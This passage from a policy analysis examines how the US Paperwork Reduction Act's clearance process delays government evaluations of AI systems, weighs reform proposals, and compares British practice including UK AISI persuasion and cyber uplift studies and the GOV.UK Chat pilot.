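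Buck collects several accounts from former officials. Joseph Condon, a former government researcher, recalls surveys that took several years because of OIRA's process. He also recalls projects that relied on anecdotal interviews when a survey would have made them much better. Andy Feldman and Naomi Goldstein, who worked at OMB and the Department of Health and Human Services, describe a hypothetical job training programme for veterans. If it starts before the evaluators get clearance, they can no longer record how the veterans were doing beforehand.

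The same could happen with the benefits chatbot. If the agency launched it everywhere while OMB was still considering the trial, the agency could no longer measure how well applicants understood the rules without the chatbot. It could avoid this by holding back the launch in some areas, or partly make up for the missing data by using error rates from its existing records.

The harshest account is Reason's *The Paperwork Reduction Act Created a Paperwork Explosion* (2025), by a former chief technology officer of the Department of Veterans Affairs. The department needed a study for a report that Congress had required, but final approval for the study came after the report's deadline. The department also wanted to add a checkbox to its disability form so that veterans could enrol in health care at the same time. OIRA took nearly a year to reply that the change did not need its approval.

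The same official proposed replacing many of the department's forms with a single online form that would ask each veteran only the necessary questions. OIRA responded that the department must first submit every possible version for public comment. If OIRA took the same view of an AI interviewer that adapts its follow-up questions to each answer, no agency could get clearance for it, because nobody could list all the questions in advance. This is one side's account of events more than a decade ago, and OIRA has since encouraged agencies to describe types of changes in advance instead.

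Agencies have also made heavy use of the faster routes. Shapiro counted 80 individual surveys under generic clearances in 2007 and 1,102 in 2017. Commerce, NIST's parent department, ran 844 such surveys from 2006 to 2017. These counts weaken any claim that the Act stops agencies from doing research, but they don't show how many studies agencies abandoned, because OIRA has no record of studies that were never proposed.

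### Why officials seek clearance they do not need

Between 2010 and 2024, OMB issued nine memoranda about exemptions and shortcuts under the Act. The last, in 2024, repeated advice on user tests that some officials had resisted since 2016. When OIRA showed an early version to the kind of officials who would apply it, they did not think it clearly authorized them to run user tests without approval. According to Bain and Pahlka, this surprised the memorandum's writers, who completely reworded it over several drafts.

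Mechanick attributes the caution partly to incentives. An official who demands an unnecessary clearance will almost certainly not be reprimanded, but one who wrongly calls a collection exempt may get into serious trouble. The delay mainly hurts other people, such as the team building the chatbot and the applicants who use it.

Lawyers may also have better reasons for caution than they did in 2016. OMB's guidance does not bind the courts, and in 2024 the Supreme Court ruled in *Loper Bright* that judges should not defer to agencies' interpretations of unclear laws. Mechanick thinks challenges to OMB's exemptions would now be serious.

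Some of the fear is much less reasonable. The former Veterans Affairs official was regularly warned that it was illegal to ask veterans questions without clearance, and heard colleagues worry about "PRA jail", which does not exist. *Reason* also claims that the Department of Commerce's guidance threatens to freeze an agency's whole budget for asking even one question without approval. The claim may be exaggerated for effect, but such a threat could easily discourage NIST's evaluators.

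Accusations do happen, though. ACUS (2012) had to answer a complaint that Shapiro had violated the Act while researching it. Agencies also sometimes skip review that the Act requires. GAO found that about 5% of the forms on four agencies' websites lacked OMB's approval, nearly always because officials wrongly believed the forms were exempt. If agencies simply told their staff to be bolder, they would probably run more user tests but also break the law more often.

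*Reason* calls the 2024 memorandum "meaningless progress" because agencies were still submitting plans for user research to OIRA in April 2025. That was only five months after the memorandum, and some user research needs clearance. The memorandum also recommended including plans for user tests in requests to approve forms, so some agencies may have been following its advice. No published count appears to show whether agencies now run more user tests without asking OIRA.

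The memorandum never mentions AI, so officials could well be even more cautious about it. An official who hesitated to let colleagues watch veterans fill in a web form is unlikely to be the first to decide that testing a chatbot's advice is exempt.

### Reviews that saved people time

The best evidence for OIRA's review comes from individual cases, most of which are described by Mechanick, a critic of the Act. Drivers of commercial vehicles once had to file an inspection report even if they found nothing wrong. OIRA noticed during its review that 95% of the reports recorded no defect, and it worked with the regulator to abolish those reports. That saved drivers a great deal of paperwork and made it easier for the regulator to concentrate on vehicles with defects.

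Kyle Gardiner, an OIRA desk officer, helped the Social Security Administration put its disability recertification process online. The new form already contained people's earlier answers, so they no longer had to repeat everything to show that they still qualified. Mechanick believes this saved an enormous amount of time, though he gives no figure. OIRA also pressed the agency to address overpayments, which people on low incomes may have to repay after spending the money. It approved a form on the subject only after the agency promised to work on the causes.

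OIRA sees requests from across the government, so it can spot duplicates that an individual agency would miss. It found that the Coast Guard and the customs service were demanding similar information from commercial ships, and it has worked with the customs service to end the duplication. It also ensured that people bringing dogs into the country would not have to send the same form to two agencies.

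OIRA review could become useful to AI companies. If NIST, the FTC and another part of the Commerce Department all planned to ask leading developers about their safety tests, OIRA would be well placed to suggest a single questionnaire. In one of the few arguments in this debate that mention AI directly, Mechanick says that a demand for information from every major US AI company could be extremely important and burdensome even though it would go to fewer than 50 recipients. He thinks OMB should review such requests.

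The Act can also help people resist intrusive demands. In a 2020 article for the Cato Institute, Shapiro recalls that in 2017 a presidential commission on elections asked states for voter data and claimed that the Act did not apply. States that refused and advocacy groups that went to court cited the Act among other laws, and President Trump eventually disbanded the commission. If a federal agency demanded transcripts of residents' conversations with state benefits chatbots, states might object on similar grounds.

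Most of these cases involve compulsory paperwork that affects large numbers of people, often for years. An AI evaluation usually takes much less of the public's time. GAO reports that the public spent an estimated 10.5 billion hours on federal information collections in fiscal year 2023, 17.5 million times the hours the chatbot trial would take. Reducing burden is therefore a weak reason to review most AI evaluations.

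Reducing the paperwork burden is a better reason for review when an agency surveys businesses, because small requests add up. Shapiro and a colleague surveyed 322 owners and senior managers of small businesses in the Midwest, who reported that their employees spent an average of 2.8 hours a week on government forms. Of those surveyed, 43% said that record-keeping and reporting rules had a significant impact on their business, compared with 29% for worker safety rules. However, OIRA reviews each collection separately, so its review does little to limit the total.

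### Voluntary surveys

The White House reviews even voluntary questionnaires, and critics often ask why. According to Mechanick, Shapiro answers that the public often thinks they are compulsory.

Pressure to take part is a serious concern for the chatbot trial. A family whose food assistance is due for renewal might worry that refusing an invitation from the agency that pays it would count against them. An outside reviewer could insist that the first line of the invitation say that taking part will not affect anyone's benefits. The concern is much weaker for an uplift study in which a university pays students to take part, since they have volunteered and would lose only the payment by leaving.

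Shapiro also points out that most voluntary collections gather statistics, and he thinks review helps statistical collections most. Susan Dudley, who led OIRA from 2007 to 2009, notes that agencies can use voluntary surveys to estimate the costs and benefits of proposed regulations. A badly designed survey about AI could therefore harm many people who never answered it, by leading an agency to adopt a bad rule or keep a bad chatbot.

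### Whether a reviewer would catch a bad AI survey

Suppose that 40% of applicants regularly use the agency's website and that 85% of them would understand the chatbot's answers, compared with 60% of other applicants. The true figure for all applicants is then 70%:

0.4 × 85% + 0.6 × 60% = 70%

If the agency recruited all 1,200 participants through its website, it would get a result of about 85%, with a margin of error of about two percentage points. The result would look precise but would be 15 points too high. A random sample of 100 applicants would have a margin of error of about nine points but would usually be closer to the true figure.

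OIRA would probably notice this mistake, because it checks whether a survey's results can be generalised and oversees the government's statistical policy. It has also pressed agencies to translate their forms more consistently, so it might ask whether the trial would include people who speak little English.

Problems specific to AI would be easier to miss. The agency might give participants unrealistically simple questions, or the vendor might change the model halfway through the trial. The former Veterans Affairs official writes that OIRA has no expertise in technology or user research. That may be too sweeping, but a reviewer can know how to draw a sample without being able to judge whether someone has scored a chatbot's answers correctly.

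OMB approval does not guarantee that a survey question is well worded. For example, OMB had approved the Census Bureau's survey, yet the survey's main AI question kept its narrow wording from 2023 until November 2025. OMB may have raised the problem privately, but if so, its advice took two years to have any effect.

Reviewers also have little time. According to GAO, agencies submitted 8,613 requests between April 2022 and April 2024 that OMB later approved, or about 17 per working day. Bain and Pahlka put OIRA's staff at fewer than 50 in November 2024, and those staff also review regulations, among other duties. OIRA staff told Shapiro in 2018 that desk officers sometimes put aside more demanding reviews to meet the short deadlines for generic clearances. If agencies submitted many more small AI studies through generic clearances, a large AI trial under ordinary review might wait longer.

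Mechanick warned in April 2025 that recent initiatives might be adding substantially to the workload, but there appear to be no published figures on how many people worked on these reviews in 2025 or 2026. Staff shortages, the change of administration, or both might explain why OMB put the Census Bureau's AI interviews on hold in early 2025.

### Delay and short-lived systems

Delay matters more when the thing being tested will soon be replaced. Suppose a study takes three months and its results are useful only until the replacement arrives. If an agency starts testing a new form immediately and keeps the form for ten years, it can use the results for 117 months. The two comment periods and OMB's review take about four months, and waiting that long for clearance would reduce the 117 months by 3%. If the agency replaces its chatbot's model after one year, it can use the results of testing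 that model for nine months at most, and the same wait would reduce that time by 44%.

Review may still be worth the delay if many studies would be worthless without it. The last column below shows how many would have to be worthless to justify the delay, on the generous assumption that review would fix four out of five of them.

| What the agency tests | Wait for review | Useful time lost | Share of studies that must be worthless without review |
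|---|---|---|---|
| Form kept for ten years | Four months | 3% | 4% |
| Chatbot model kept for two years | Four months | 19% | 23% |
| Chatbot model kept for one year | Four months | 44% | 50% |
| Chatbot model kept for one year | Ten business days | 6% | 7% |

Reviewing the form is worthwhile if as few as one study in 25 would fail completely without review. For a model that the agency keeps for a year, half of all studies would have to fail without it, which seems unlikely for a team with a competent statistician. But a ten-day review would be worthwhile even if only 7% of studies were worthless without it, so there is still a case for quick review of AI trials even if a four-month wait isn't justified.

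These figures overstate the loss from delay in some cases. An agency that applies for clearance before it chooses a model may lose no useful time, and findings about which words confuse applicants can still apply after the model has been replaced several times. The calculation also leaves out the harm a worthless study can do. If a bad sample convinced the agency that 85% of applicants understood a chatbot when only 70% did, the agency might close the telephone line that the other 30% relied on.

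## Proposals to change the law

Almost everyone who proposes changing the Act has ordinary forms and surveys in mind, but the nine-month calendar for the chatbot trial can be used to estimate roughly how each change would affect an AI evaluation. The two notices, the first comment period and OMB's review take 130 of the 270 days. The agency's own work takes the other 140, with 70 days before the first notice and 70 after the first comment period.

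Dropping the first comment period could also shorten the later half of the agency's work, because there would be no comments to answer and perhaps no second internal review. The lower figure in each estimate below therefore counts only the steps the law would drop, while the higher figure also assumes that the agency's work would be 70 days shorter.

### One comment period, or none

Mechanick, who worked in OIRA's front office before he joined the Niskanen Center, proposes six amendments. The most useful for a one-off AI study would replace the two comment periods with a single 30-day period. The agency would publish its finished questionnaire, OMB would start its review while the public commented, and OMB would then have up to 30 more days to decide. According to Buck, Shapiro's 2012 report for ACUS and a 2020 Data Foundation report also recommended merging the two periods.

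This change would save 65 to 135 days for the chatbot trial. If work began on 1 February 2027, the trial could start in late August, or in mid-June at best, instead of late October. Mechanick expects the change to remove more than two-thirds of the time approval now takes. That is about right for the comment periods, which would fall from 90 days to 30. The full nine-month process would shorten by between a quarter and a half, and the agency would have to draft its request faster to save more.

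An agency that already works efficiently would gain less from Mechanick's plan. It can now use the 60-day comment period to improve its questionnaire, but under the plan it would still need those weeks to prepare the questionnaire before the only comment period began.

Mechanick's main argument for requiring only one comment period is consistency. Even the most important federal regulations need only one, generally of at least 30 days, and a form that accompanies a proposed regulation already gets only one. The main objection concerns the few collections that attract useful comments, such as statistical surveys. Outside experts would have just 30 days to notice a rigorous AI trial, and by then the agency would have settled its design. But the agency could choose to give them longer.

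Another of Mechanick's amendments would let OMB waive public comment altogether on the same grounds that let agencies skip it for regulations. The Administrative Procedure Act, the 1946 law on how agencies make rules, allows this when comment is "impracticable, unnecessary, or contrary to the public interest". Mechanick considers these grounds broader than the Paperwork Reduction Act's test for emergency clearance, and easier to apply to new situations because courts have interpreted them so often. He would also drop the 180-day limit on emergency approvals.

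A waiver would save the chatbot trial 70 to 140 days, but the trial might not qualify. The agency could argue that comment is unnecessary because so few notices attract any. But courts have usually limited "unnecessary" to minor matters, and a trial that may decide the future of a public service is not obviously minor. The waiver would better suit an agency with only six weeks' access to an unreleased model. However, agencies short of time might claim a waiver routinely, and OMB would have to police them.

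Mechanick would also let agencies skip public comment on an ongoing collection if they commit to reviewing it regularly, for example every 90 days, and updating it where appropriate in response to feedback from the people who fill it in. If an agency broke that commitment, OIRA could shorten the approval. Buck gives an example, from a book by Pahlka, of a delay this might prevent. When the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau asked OIRA for permission to continue research on its financial education programmes, the research had to stop for two months while OIRA invited public comment on the request.

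The chatbot trial would save no time, because it happens only once. A permanent questionnaire at the end of every chatbot conversation would save the same 70 to 140 days as under a waiver, and the agency could correct a confusing question without waiting. But if the agency rewrote its questions each time it updated the model, it could not tell whether people's answers changed because of the new model or the new wording. It would need to keep a core set of questions unchanged.

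### Categories that OMB could exempt

Because OMB's guidance does not bind the courts, Mechanick wants Congress to let OMB make binding rules that exempt whole categories of collections, either from public comment or from review as well. He suggests three categories to begin with:

- collections for which the agency has found a way of consulting people that is at least as good as a notice in the *Federal Register*;
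- clearly voluntary collections whose statistical methods do not need review;
- studies that a recognised scientific body has already recommended or approved.

The chatbot trial would fit the first category if the agency had shown its questionnaire to applicants, caseworkers and a statistician. The agency would then avoid the comment periods and save 70 to 140 days. The trial would not fit the second category, because it depends on its statistical methods. That category would suit a simpler study, such as asking forty state officials what help they need in testing AI, which the agency could start within five business days.

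The third category could matter most for uplift studies. Mechanick mentions the National Academies, which advise the government on science, and university-affiliated research bodies as possible approvers. He would give these studies fast-track approval too. If the chatbot trial qualified and OMB took five business days, the agency would save 123 to 193 days. The rules would have to prevent an agency from hiring a university to run a study and then treating that university's approval as independent.

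This amendment would have no practical effect until OMB wrote the rules, which would normally go through public comment. A later administration could also rewrite them. Mechanick prefers this flexibility because he thinks Congress would struggle to define the right categories and would be unwise to make them permanent.

His remaining proposal on exemptions is to write OMB's existing shortcuts, such as generic clearance, into the statute. This would not change the trial's schedule, but officials who doubt that OMB's advice on user tests would hold up in court would have less reason to demand clearance anyway. The wording would matter for AI, because a clause that protected only tests of forms and websites would leave room for the same doubts about tests of chatbots.

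### Longer approvals

Mechanick would let OMB approve any collection for up to five years instead of three, and learn from experience which ones need more frequent review. In 2012, ACUS recommended a narrower change that would have Congress let OMB define a subset of collections eligible for five-year approval.

Mechanick estimates that the number of approvals could fall by up to 40%, which assumes that every approval runs its full term, so that agencies seek one every five years instead of every three. The actual fall would be smaller because new studies would still need a first approval. Extensions without changes made up about 30% of recent reviews, so cutting those by 40% would reduce the total by about 12%. Fewer renewals with changes would reduce the total further.

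Extending clearances by two years would not speed up approval of a first AI study, unless OIRA's staff used the time saved on renewals to review new requests faster. An agency with a generic clearance for chatbot tests would benefit more, because it could renew the clearance less often.

Mechanick opposes altogether removing the limit on the length of approvals, because OIRA can do little to make an agency update a collection before its approval expires. This problem is worse for forms that ask about AI than for most others. A questionnaire about chatbots that OMB approved for five years in early 2022 would still be in use in early 2027, even though it predates the release of ChatGPT.

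### Delegated review and a higher threshold

Shapiro's 2012 report recommended that OMB let a few agencies review their own collections that would take less than 100,000 hours of the public's time and raise no new legal, policy or methodological issues. OMB would audit the results after two years and, if the arrangement had worked, extend it to all agencies. Shapiro believed that OMB could do this under existing law. Buck supports the idea and notes that even among collections of up to 100,000 hours, only 12% drew any comments.

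The chatbot trial's 600 hours are far below that limit, but OMB might decide that testing a language model on benefit applicants raises new methodological issues. Otherwise, the agency would save about 30 days if the second comment period remained and about 65 if it were also removed. The plan's weakness is its reliance on agencies' own reviews, which GAO found have often been poor.

A simpler proposal is to raise the threshold for clearance from ten people to 1,000. Buck takes the idea from former officials Andy Feldman and Naomi Goldstein and calls it one of the most promising reforms. The change would exempt most uplift studies, including one with 126 or even 500 participants.

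The chatbot trial has 1,200 participants, so it would still go through the whole process. The agency could avoid that and save 130 to 200 days by recruiting 999 people instead. The smallest difference the trial could reliably detect between the two groups would rise only from about 6.5 percentage points to about 7. But the Act counts everyone the agency asks, so sending a standard screening form to 3,000 people to find the 999 would still trigger the process.

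Mechanick objects that a higher threshold would also exempt information demands on AI companies and states from review. He argues that raising it only for individuals would not solve this, because an agency could send the same questions to the companies' chief executives. Limiting the higher threshold to voluntary questions would answer much of this objection, though companies may feel they cannot refuse a regulator. Mechanick also points out that small tests of draft questions can shape very influential surveys. The Census Bureau's interviews about AI, for example, involved at most 30 businesses.

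### Exempting voluntary collections or evaluations

Many reformers would exempt every voluntary collection from the normal review, which Congress could do by adding a subsection to the Act. Buck argues that this would suit the Act's purpose, since the Act's main sanction protects people from penalties and nobody faces a penalty for ignoring a voluntary survey. The exemption would save 130 to 200 days for the chatbot trial and would also cover nearly all field tests, uplift studies and surveys of AI users.

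Buck accepts that the objections Shapiro reports, about public confusion and statistical quality, have some merit. Statistical quality is a particular concern for an AI evaluation, because the features that make it useful, such as a representative sample and a comparison group, are the ones a statistical reviewer can best check.

Feldman and Goldstein would also exempt evaluations of federal programmes if the agency has its own strong standards and quality controls. That exemption addresses the statistical objection more directly. The chatbot trial would probably qualify as an evaluation of how food assistance reaches people. A NIST experiment on whether a commercial model helps novices write malicious software would be harder to fit under the exemption, because the model is not a federal programme. Agencies without evaluation staff might also not qualify.

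### Repeal

Buck's most radical option is to abolish the clearance process, which is set out mainly in two sections of the Act. OIRA would still review proposed regulations under a separate presidential order. Buck notes that the government operated without the Act until 1980. However, the 1942 law already required agencies to undergo review.

Repeal would save the chatbot trial the same 130 to 200 days as an exemption, or at most 170 if the trial needed a new privacy notice. The harm would be mostly outside AI evaluation, because nobody at OIRA would look for duplicate forms or press agencies to drop useless ones. Congress would also have to amend the provision that lets people ignore collections without a valid control number. If it abolished clearance but kept that provision, people could argue that no new federal form was enforceable.

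| Proposal | Days saved on the chatbot trial | Does it help a one-off study? |
|---|---|---|
| One 30-day comment period | 65–135 | Yes |
| Waiver on the grounds used for regulations | 70–140 | Only with a good reason for skipping comment |
| Continuous feedback instead of comment | 0 | No, only collections in continuing use |
| OMB exempts well-consulted studies from comment | 70–140 | Yes, once OMB has made the rule |
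| OMB fast-tracks studies approved by scientific bodies | 123–193 | Yes, with such approval |
| Existing shortcuts written into law | 0 | Mainly user tests |
| Approval for five years | 0 | No, only renewals and generic clearances |
| Agencies review their own small collections | 30–65 | Yes, if it raises no new issues |
| Threshold of 1,000 people | 0, or 130–200 with 999 participants | Yes, if small enough |
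| Exemption for voluntary collections or programme evaluations | 130–200 | Yes |
| Repeal | 130–200 | Yes |

These savings apply to agencies that use the ordinary route. An agency that already had a generic clearance covering rigorous chatbot trials would wait only about two weeks for OMB under current law, so most of the proposals would make little difference to it.

### Exemptions one bill at a time

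Congress has not substantially changed the Act since 1995, but it has exempted a growing number of activities from it. In *Don't just poke holes in the PRA*, Mechanick (2025) searched legislation and then checked each bill to count those that contained an exemption.

| Period | Bills with an exemption | Enacted | Share enacted |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2013–2018 | 56 | 8 | 14% |
| 2019–2024 | 241 | 16 | 7% |

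The number of bills more than quadrupled and the number enacted doubled. The sponsors range from Elizabeth Warren on the left to Ted Cruz on the right. The count probably overstates the number of separate ideas, since sponsors often reintroduce failed bills in the next Congress or introduce the same bill in both chambers.

Mechanick thinks these exemptions make the system worse. Nobody keeps a list of them, so OMB does not know what it is missing, its public database becomes less complete, and duplication becomes harder to find. He cites a current exemption for information from providers of post-acute care, such as rehabilitation after a hospital stay, and notes that no one is responsible for checking whether other agencies ask for the same data. Repealing the Act would at least force the government to build another way to coordinate its questions, whereas each small exemption weakens the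 old system but leaves it in place.

If Congress separately exempted NIST, the FTC and the Department of Homeland Security from the Act when they study AI, all three might ask developers similar questions about safety tests in slightly different formats, and OIRA would have no chance to combine the questions.

One argument for a narrow exemption is that it can pass while general reform waits. A bill to exempt one office at the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates financial markets, from the Act shows that such a bill can win support easily and still move slowly. The office, led by the Advocate for Small Business Capital Formation, asks small companies about the difficulties they have in raising money. According to the *Congressional Record* (2025), the bill's sponsor, Young Kim, quoted a former head of the office as saying that it had needed a year to get permission to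 collect registration details for its annual forum and ask a few basic questions about the audience. Nobody spoke against the bill. The SEC's advocate for investors already has an exemption.

The *Improving Access to Small Business Information Act*, H.R. 3351, provides that the advocate's actions "shall not be a 'collection of information'" under the main part of the Paperwork Reduction Act, but it restores some of that law's duties. The Congressional Budget Office explained in an estimate for the House that the advocate would still have to estimate the burden of its questions, verify that they were necessary and tell people how it would use their answers, but would no longer need OMB's approval or have to publish notices.

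The House passed the bill on 21 July 2025 by 387 votes to 12, according to PRIA. Katie Britt, a Republican, and Catherine Cortez Masto, a Democrat, introduced a Senate version on 10 December. The next day the House passed the exemption again as part of the INVEST Act, a package of more than 20 bills on investment and small business, according to the Office of Rep. Young Kim (2025). The package passed more narrowly, by 302 votes to 123, and by March 2026 was with a Senate committee, according to the Congressional Research Service (2026).

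The exemption does not appear to have become law by December 2026, more than sixteen months after the first vote. Congress enacted 16 exemptions in the six years to 2024 but no general reform of clearance, so seeking an exemption still looks more promising for anyone who wants a change soon. Any such bill is unlikely to pass, though, since more than nine in ten exemption bills from those years failed.

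### AI bills and action in 2026

Several bills would give NIST's AI centre a basis in statute. In June 2026 Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan released a draft of the *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026*, which would also override state regulation of AI for three years, according to Nextgov's *Lawmakers propose AI framework that would preempt state laws for 3 years* (2026). Other sections cover voluntary reports on the use of AI and questions about AI in federal surveys. The *American Leadership in AI Act* has a title on standards, testing and evaluation that also covers the centre. The *Future of Artificial Intelligence Innovation Act of 2026*, which senators introduced in February, covers voluntary standards, evaluation tools and places to test AI.

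A bill that established the centre in law, or instructed it to evaluate AI, would not exempt its studies from clearance unless it did so expressly, as H.R. 3351 does. Without an express exemption, the new duties would mean the centre needed clearance more often. For example, if it sent ten companies a standard form for voluntary reports on their use of AI, the form would be a collection of information. No exemption specifically for AI evaluation appears to have become law.

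The centre has had three names since it began, so the wording of an exemption could matter more than usual. A clause that applied to "the Center for AI Standards and Innovation" would leave room for argument about whether it covered the centre under its current name. Exempting a type of study by NIST would be safer.

No bill to reform clearance as a whole appears to have advanced in 2026, and the White House has shown little sign of acting. In August, OMB's entry in the government's agenda of planned regulations listed only one proposed rule, which was about grants. The agenda is weak evidence of OMB's plans, since OMB has usually changed its approach to the Act through memoranda, which do not need to be listed there.

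### What a narrow exemption for AI would need

The objections to broader exemptions suggest terms for a narrow one. The terms and figures here are analysis, not a published proposal.

The exemption would cover studies of how well an AI system works, how safe it is or how it affects the people who use it. Participation would have to be voluntary, and the invitation would have to state clearly that refusing would not affect anyone's benefits or dealings with the agency. The exemption would apply only to individuals answering for themselves, so demands to AI companies and state governments would still be subject to review, as would questions to a company's executives about its business.

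A cap of 3,000 hours per study would cover the 600-hour chatbot trial, an uplift study with 126 people for three hours each, or a field test in which 3,000 people each spent an hour with a system. Agencies might split a large study into smaller ones to stay under the cap, so studies conducted within a year that have the same questions and purpose should count as one.

Ethics review would protect participants from risks that OIRA is not equipped to judge, such as a chatbot that gives a distressed person bad advice. It could take place while the agency prepared the study. But an ethics committee mainly considers whether a study is ethical, and may not notice a flawed sample, such as one made up only of visitors to the agency's own website. The exemption should therefore give OMB's statisticians ten business days to object, after which the study could begin. This would save 116 to 186 days on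 the chatbot trial, compared with 130 to 200 under a complete exemption.

Publication would replace some of the scrutiny that comment periods are supposed to provide. The agency would post its questions, sampling plan and burden estimate before the study, and publish its results within a year. It could withhold details that would help someone carry out an attack, but not the fact that the study took place. A public register of these studies would also address Mechanick's complaint that nobody keeps track of exemptions, and researchers could use it to find questions worth repeating.

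Congress could make the exemption expire after five years unless renewed. By then the register would show how many studies agencies had run and how often OMB had objected. If agencies had run very few despite the exemption, something other than the clearance requirement would almost certainly be the reason. If OMB had found serious faults in many of the studies, the case for ordinary review would be stronger.

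## How other countries approve surveys and user tests of AI

Some changes that reformers want in the US are already normal practice in Britain, where departments mostly approve their own surveys. This has allowed the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), the British government's AI evaluation body, to run far larger experiments on people than any NIST has published. But the institute also has more money and staff than most public bodies, so the rules alone don't explain its speed.

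### Who approves a survey in Britain

British survey controls were designed mainly to protect businesses and local authorities. The Government Statistical Service's *Approving New Surveys Of Businesses or Local Authorities* (2019) is a checklist for the official who approves each department's surveys. Like OIRA, the official considers whether the survey is necessary, whether the data already exist and whether anyone has tested the questions. A central unit has to see the plan first only if the survey would cost businesses or local authorities more than £80,000 to complete, or if it has a sample of more than 5,000 individuals and takes at least 15 minutes. The chatbot trial, with 1,200 people, is well below the 5,000-person threshold.

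The controls may now be even narrower. HMRC (2024), the British tax authority, says that since 2011–12 they have covered only surveys used to produce official statistics. The Government Analysis Function's *Monitoring and reducing respondent burden* (2020), which is under review, only encourages departments to appoint a survey officer. A department that tests its own chatbot is not normally producing official statistics, so the controls would probably not cover the trial.

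The UK Government Statistical Service's *Definition of a Statistical Survey* (2019) covers only structured inquiries that produce aggregated data, so it excludes user tests that involve watching someone use a website and talking to them about it. It also excludes questionnaires that people find and answer for themselves, such as those on websites. In the US, these questionnaires would generally need clearance.

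In 1972 an MP asked whether the government would let the central unit veto surveys it considered too expensive, unnecessary or badly designed, according to Hansard's *Statistical surveys*. The minister promised only to make a statement soon. The later checklist still left approval to the department.

The British government also pushes its digital teams to do more user research. Its Service Standard, which new public digital services are expected to meet, requires teams to understand their users' needs, and assessors look for evidence that they do. A British team that had never tested its chatbot on ordinary users would probably have trouble passing an assessment, whereas OMB only recommends user tests.

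### Ethics and spending checks

Some departments have their own ethics reviews. The Home Office (2021), which is responsible for immigration and policing, set up a board for user research, and researchers must get its approval to recruit people from certain groups. The groups listed in the Home Office's *Ethics board approval* include prisoners, children under 16, people who cannot read and people who do not speak English. The Scottish Government's *Planning user research for your project* requires staff to get an ethics plan signed off before any user research begins.

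This can make a small study harder to start in Britain than in the US. If the Home Office wanted to watch six people who speak no English use a visa chatbot through a translation tool, it would need approval from its ethics board. The Paperwork Reduction Act would not apply to a US agency running a test this small.

Expensive studies may also need spending approval. In May 2025 the government's £1 million survey of its own staff had to pass a spending control (Cabinet Office, 2025). Most such controls ended on 1 April 2026, according to the Cabinet Office's *CO Commercial Assurance*. The control on communications remains. It covers opinion polls that inform government publicity, and has a three-stage approval process for spending above £100,000. The chatbot trial would probably not fall under this control. Its 600 hours of participants' time would cost £7,200 at £12 an hour, a rate UK AISI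 has paid.

### UK AISI's experiments on persuasion

The institute's largest published experiment tested whether chatbots can change people's political views. Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025), in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, recruited 76,977 British adults through Prolific, a company that finds paid participants for online studies. Each person rated their agreement with a political statement before and after talking to one of 19 language models. The models argued for positions on 707 issues.

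The most effective instruction was to give people facts and evidence. It moved opinions by an average of 10.6 percentage points, compared with 8.3 when the model was only told to be persuasive. But some of the most persuasive models became less accurate when they followed this instruction. For one version of GPT-4o, 62% of claims were accurate, compared with 78% under other instructions. A benchmark could have measured the accuracy, but the researchers had to test the conversations on people to learn that the less accurate ones were more persuasive.

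The study ran from 4 December 2024 to 12 May 2025, and the paper appeared in July. One of the models was a version of GPT-4o dated 27 March 2025, so the researchers finished testing it on the public no more than 46 days after its release. In the US, a first comment period that opened on the day of release would still have had two weeks left.

The experiment was also large by US standards. Its 91,000 persuasive conversations averaged nine minutes each, or about 13,650 hours in total, not counting time spent on the questionnaires. That is nearly as much as NIST's generic clearance for decision science allows for all its studies in a year.

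Ethics committees at Oxford and MIT approved the research, as did UK AISI's Research Assurance Board. The paper does not record how long the approvals took.

Later experiments showed why it helps to be able to repeat such work quickly. In *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions*, Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026) tested whether people would act on what a chatbot told them. They recruited 8,000 people over six days in September 2025 and 9,950 over 13 days in March 2026, and published the results in April. In the second experiment, a conversation with a persuasive chatbot made people 19.7 percentage points more likely to sign a real petition. The methods that changed opinions most were not the ones that produced the most signatures, so the earlier study, which measured only opinions, is a weaker guide to AI's effect on behaviour.

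A third paper, *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026), compared chatbots with elite debaters. The chatbots changed people's views by 4.6 percentage points more than the debaters did, even though the debaters had chosen the issues and had about eight hours of paid preparation. The researchers contacted participants again in September 2026, between five and ten months after most of the conversations about political issues. Among those who replied, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. Without the follow-up, readers might have greatly overestimated the lasting effect. A US agency that had not included a follow-up in its original request would probably need a new round of public comment to add one.

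### British uplift studies

UK AISI also commissioned RAND to test whether AI helps people carry out cyberattacks, which is the kind of uplift study that NIST is now writing guidance on. *Investigating the potential use of frontier AI models for offensive cyberattacks* (Aguirre, van Soest and colleagues, 2026) describes the results. Between September 2025 and January 2026, 157 people attempted cybersecurity challenges, half of them with AI. On the easiest complete attack, access to AI raised the completion rate by 18 percentage points among novices and by 5 points among more technical participants. Most of the estimates for complete attacks were not statistically significant, and nearly everyone failed the harder attacks with or without AI.

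RAND published the results on 28 May 2026, about four months after the trial ended. The results concern models released in 2025, and newer models may help attackers more. The trial would probably have needed clearance if NIST had commissioned it.

The AI Security Institute's *AI and the future of work* describes a pilot in which 500 people from Prolific did ordinary work tasks. Those with access to AI produced work that scored 25% higher on average, but they were not significantly faster. The researchers divided participants among four tasks. If the split was even, each task had about 63 people with AI and 63 without, just enough for a good chance of detecting a moderate effect. The institute therefore treats its results for individual tasks as preliminary.

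### GOV.UK Chat

The closest British equivalent to the benefits chatbot is GOV.UK Chat, which answers the public's questions using guidance on the government's main website. Its developers at the Government Digital Service first asked colleagues to test it and to try to make it give answers it shouldn't. The developers then tested it with a dozen users and, in late 2023, invited 1,000 people to use it. Each phase lasted a couple of weeks.

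The Government Digital Service's *The findings of our first generative AI experiment* (2024) reports that nearly 70% of 157 survey respondents found the AI's answers useful, but that the answers were less accurate than GOV.UK requires. Some people dismissed the warnings about mistakes because they trusted the GOV.UK name. Tests on stored questions would have missed this problem.

A public pilot of GOV.UK Chat began in November 2024 with a link on selected business pages. The Government Digital Service's *We’re running a private beta of GOV.UK Chat* (2024) estimated that collecting the data would take four weeks. 10,136 people asked 23,838 questions. Researchers gave 99 study participants five timed tasks each, analysed 576 survey responses and asked 15 people to keep diaries. A second pilot, in the GOV.UK phone app, had 641 users over four weeks, according to the Government Digital Service's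 *5 things we learned testing GOV.UK Chat* (2026).

A US agency would not have needed clearance to analyse the conversations, have experts score the answers or watch people use the app, but it would probably have needed clearance for the timed tasks and the published surveys.

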